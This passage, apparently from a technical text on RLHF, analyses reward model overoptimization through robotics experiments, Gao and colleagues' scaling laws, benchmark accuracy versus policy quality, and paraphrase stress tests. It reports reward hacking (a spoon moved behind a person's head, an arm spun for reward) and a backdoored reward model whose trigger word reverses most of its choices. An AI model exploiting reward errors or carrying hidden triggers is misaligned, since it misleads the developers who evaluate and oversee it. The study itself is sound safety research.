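In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most trajectories. In these trajectories, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth predicts the comparisons about as well as the distance does. The fitted reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the data, and the policy learned to spin the arm. The test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs,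 so they contained almost no examples of either behavior.

More data of the same kind helped in one task and not in the others. In Feeding, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326 raised the accuracy from 89.1% to 96.0% and then 97.6%, and the success rate from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In Reacher, the accuracy also rose, from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%, but the true return rose from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never exceeded 1.3%.

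On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, by contrast, the learned reward correctly ranked the policy trained on it below the policy trained on the true reward, but policy training failed to find a high-scoring policy. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of only 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. Under the learned reward, their returns were 191 and 816.

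Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up. Several changes affected the policy far more than the accuracy:

- **Distracting features.** In Reacher, performance fell almost linearly with the number of input features that don't affect the true reward, while removing them raised test accuracy only slightly. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, is one that really matters.
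- **Capacity.** Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily with bigger networks. In one comparison, a bigger network was closer to the true reward in EPIC distance on the states in the preference data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).
- **Noise.** When Bradley–Terry noise flipped about 3% of the labels, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were much worse.
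- **Missing information.** In Feeding, a reward model that couldn't observe the food led to 4% success, against 97% for one that observed everything relevant in the same comparison. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without observing the food.

The earlier finding that noisy choices reveal more about reward gaps than perfect ones assumed unlimited data. In a finite dataset, each flipped label is also an error that the network may fit, so the result on noise can differ without contradicting that finding.

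### Over-optimisation

Language tasks have no formula for the true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work as a substitute for it. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to as many as 90,000 of these comparisons and measured validation loss on the remaining 10,000.

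They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score rose and then fell according to

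best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain over the initial policy, and α and β are fitted constants (β is not the penalty strength here). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000.

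Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

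Gao and colleagues also tested directly whether a proxy's validation loss is enough to predict how well it holds up under optimisation. They expected two proxies with equal loss to hold up equally well, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this using best-of-n at n = 1,000.

We can explain the initial rise with the KL solution from the previous sections. If the penalty is strong, the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(t r̂) with a small t. To a first approximation, the expected true reward then rises by t × Cov(r*, r̂), and the KL divergence is t² × Var(r̂)/2. Eliminating t gives

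gain ≈ ρ s √(2 KL),

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward over the initial policy's responses to a prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the same responses. The rise therefore depends on how well r̂ does on ordinary responses, which the comparisons cover well. The later fall depends on errors among rare responses with very high learned rewards.

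If the true reward and the error were independent and normally distributed, the formula would be exact at any distance, and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that, because the gold score did fall, the errors can't all be of this kind.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern for methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the PPO formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

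Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts they drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and formed 300 pairs, up to 300,000 comparisons in all. They report that the gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

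√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance, and it fitted better than linear or square-root growth in every setting they tried, with or without label noise.

The formula comes from a simple model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and we know nothing about the others. The best of N such responses exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log N) on average, so the gain can't be much more than s√(2 log 2M), however we use the data. The KL divergence K limits the gain to s√(2K), which is the formula for the initial rise when the correlation is perfect.

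If the law holds, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the possible gain by only about 25%, and doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The KL limit should then grow only with log M.

I would be cautious about extrapolating this law. The proof assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but real reward models are useful because that assumption is false. With one good feature, as in the earlier linear example, a few comparisons are enough to rank responses that nobody compared. So the evidence for the law is how well it fits the data, and linear and square-root growth are fairly weak alternatives. Other slowly growing functions would be much harder to rule out.

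### Accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed benchmark of labelled pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well this accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

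One study measured a proxy's fit by how often it agreed with the gold model on pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. The pairs covered 2,733 distinct prompts. To evaluate the policy, the study divided the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the gold model with the same settings.

| Correlation between accuracy and policy quality | Best-of-n | PPO |
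|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Spearman (rank) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall (rank) | 0.656 | 0.465 |

A linear fit on accuracy accounts for 57% of the variance in policy quality with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. The 90 combinations also involve only ten models, which differ only in their label noise, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

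Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy should predict if errors are independent and normal. They solved their equation numerically, but it also has a simple exact solution. With ρ again the correlation between learned and true reward,

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A fraction ρ² of any gain in learned reward is real. This fraction is 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. Some proxies lay far from this curve. Even at similar accuracy, the gold score hardly fell as n grew with one gold model, but fell clearly for nearly every proxy with another.

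How well accuracy predicts the policy's performance also depends on which pairs are in the test. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted performance best when the test paired middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, pairs of very good and middling responses worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which takes the policy to responses that the gold model ranks higher. Drawing the test responses from the model they were about to train didn't reliably help. It lowered the rank correlation for best-of-n from 0.753 to 0.644 and raised it for PPO from 0.610 to 0.648.

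Calibration, meaning how well predicted choice probabilities match observed frequencies, was a very weak predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense for best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the learned rewards. For example, the reward 5, 1, 0 from the first section gives inaccurate choice probabilities, but best-of-n still picks the right response with it.

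A benchmark score also depends on the benchmark's mix of prompts and responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of four public reward models on two test sets. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2 but only 61.9% on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data. Poisoned-Reward-7B scored 41.8% on the first and 73.9% on the second. Percentages on the two sets aren't on the same scale, but these two models rank in opposite order on them.

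### The spread of the learned rewards

The gaps between learned rewards, which accuracy ignores, affect how fast a policy learns. If REINFORCE adjusts a separate score for each response, as before, the expected learned reward rises at the rate

Σ π(y)² (r̂(y) − Ĵ(π))²,

which is at most the variance of r̂ over the policy's own responses. If r̂ gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy currently produces, training will be slow, however well r̂ ranks those responses.

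Suppose one reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1.01, 1 and 0. Both rank every pair correctly, so they have the same accuracy on any set of pairs. If a policy answers A or B with equal probability, the second model changes the policy's scores a hundred times more slowly than the first. If the policy answers B or C, the two models work equally well for training. A benchmark score that ignores the policy cannot capture this difference.

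Changing the learning rate can compensate for an overall difference in scale, and Gao and colleagues note that Adam, the optimiser they used, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. But neither helps if the spread is large for some prompts and tiny for others. This uneven spread could be one reason equally accurate proxies led to different policies under PPO. It can't explain the differences under best-of-n, which depends only on rank.

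The three sets of experiments so far differ on whether a good fit predicts a good policy. Gao and colleagues found some support for it, Wen and colleagues a moderate correlation, and Tien and colleagues almost none. Much of the difference probably comes from how far each policy could move. Best-of-n can only choose among responses the initial policy already gives, and Gao and colleagues also took their comparisons from the policy's responses. PPO without a penalty can go further, and the robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments could reach positions that were almost absent from the data.

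### How far policies move

We can calculate exactly how far best-of-n moves from the original policy. A response can't become more than n times as likely as before, because it has only n chances to appear in the sample. If there are no ties, the coverage coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With n = 1,000, its square root is about 22, so the coverage bound is still informative if the reward error is small.

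Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between a response's probability after and before training exceeded e²⁵, about 70 billion. With a coverage coefficient that large, the reward error would have to be below about 0.000004 to keep the bound under 1.

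More recent figures are no smaller. The coverage coefficient is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so the divergence of 69 for DPO in Song and colleagues' summarization test puts the coefficient at about 10³⁰ or more. Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456 between two chat models of different sizes, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. This shows how poorly one model's responses can cover another's, but the divergence did not result from training one model to produce the other.

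Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a response, as they did over the steps of a trajectory. In a 200-token response, a divergence of 25 corresponds to making each token only about 13% more likely.

The bound allows very high regret at such distances, but moderate amounts of training usually help. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did, and still reached a higher peak gold score. Reward models must therefore generalise to many responses that are rare in the data.

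### Rewording

If we reword a response without changing its meaning, its true reward should stay nearly the same. Any change in r̂ is then an error we can measure without knowing r*. If a response scores 1.2 and its paraphrase 0.4, at least one score is off by 0.4 or more, whatever constant we add to r̂ for that prompt.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests this on 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's data. The procedure starts with pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. It finds the words in each response that the score is most sensitive to and has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the model scores the worse response higher, for up to 15 rounds. In a second test, the better response gets a warning at the end, such as a statement that it may be harmful, and the worse one gets a line of praise.

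| Reward model | Accuracy before | Correct choices flipped by paraphrase | Correct choices flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

For the first model, only about 37% of all pairs were ranked correctly and also withstood the paraphrasing.

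The procedure searches for rewordings that flip the ranking, changes both responses at once, and succeeds most easily when the two scores are already close, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase changes the ranking. It is also doubtful that the added phrases preserve meaning, since a careful human reader might well trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it is unreliable.

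A search for weak points is still relevant, because policy training is also a search for high scores. Training normally has less information, since it uses only the scores and not their sensitivity to each word. No policy was trained in these tests, so they don't measure how often training would find the same weaknesses.

Only the last model in the table was trained on deliberately corrupted data, which made up 10% of its examples. Inserting a single trigger word into the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct choices. Without the trigger, it had the highest accuracy of the four on this test set, so a developer choosing by that accuracy would have picked it.

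### Real human preferences

A gold reward model is easier for a proxy to learn than the preferences of a group of people. People have different tastes and can misjudge what they can't see, but a gold model gives each response one fixed score that is correct by definition. It is also a neural network similar to the proxies, so they may be able to imitate it more closely than they could imitate people. Experiments with gold models measure the harm from limited data and strong optimisation, but not the harm from comparisons that misrepresent what people value.

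We can ask people to compare the trained policy's responses with those of another policy. This checks the reward model on the responses that training led to. It takes about 1,100 comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 53% from an even split at two standard errors. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the evaluation and the training then both rely on human approval, so they tend to fail together. In the earlier example with the confidently worded answer C, people chose as if C were worth 3 when it was worth 0, so a policy that always answers C would beat the truly best policy in 73% of comparisons.

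Even judges who make no such mistakes can't measure policy regret, because nobody has the best policy to compare with. If they prefer another policy to the trained one and the Bradley–Terry model holds, we can estimate the other policy's lead in true reward, and the regret must be at least that large. A win rate of 53% implies a lead of about 0.12 if the reward gaps between responses are small. The trained policy could beat every alternative we try and still have large regret, because a much better policy may exist that nobody has trained.
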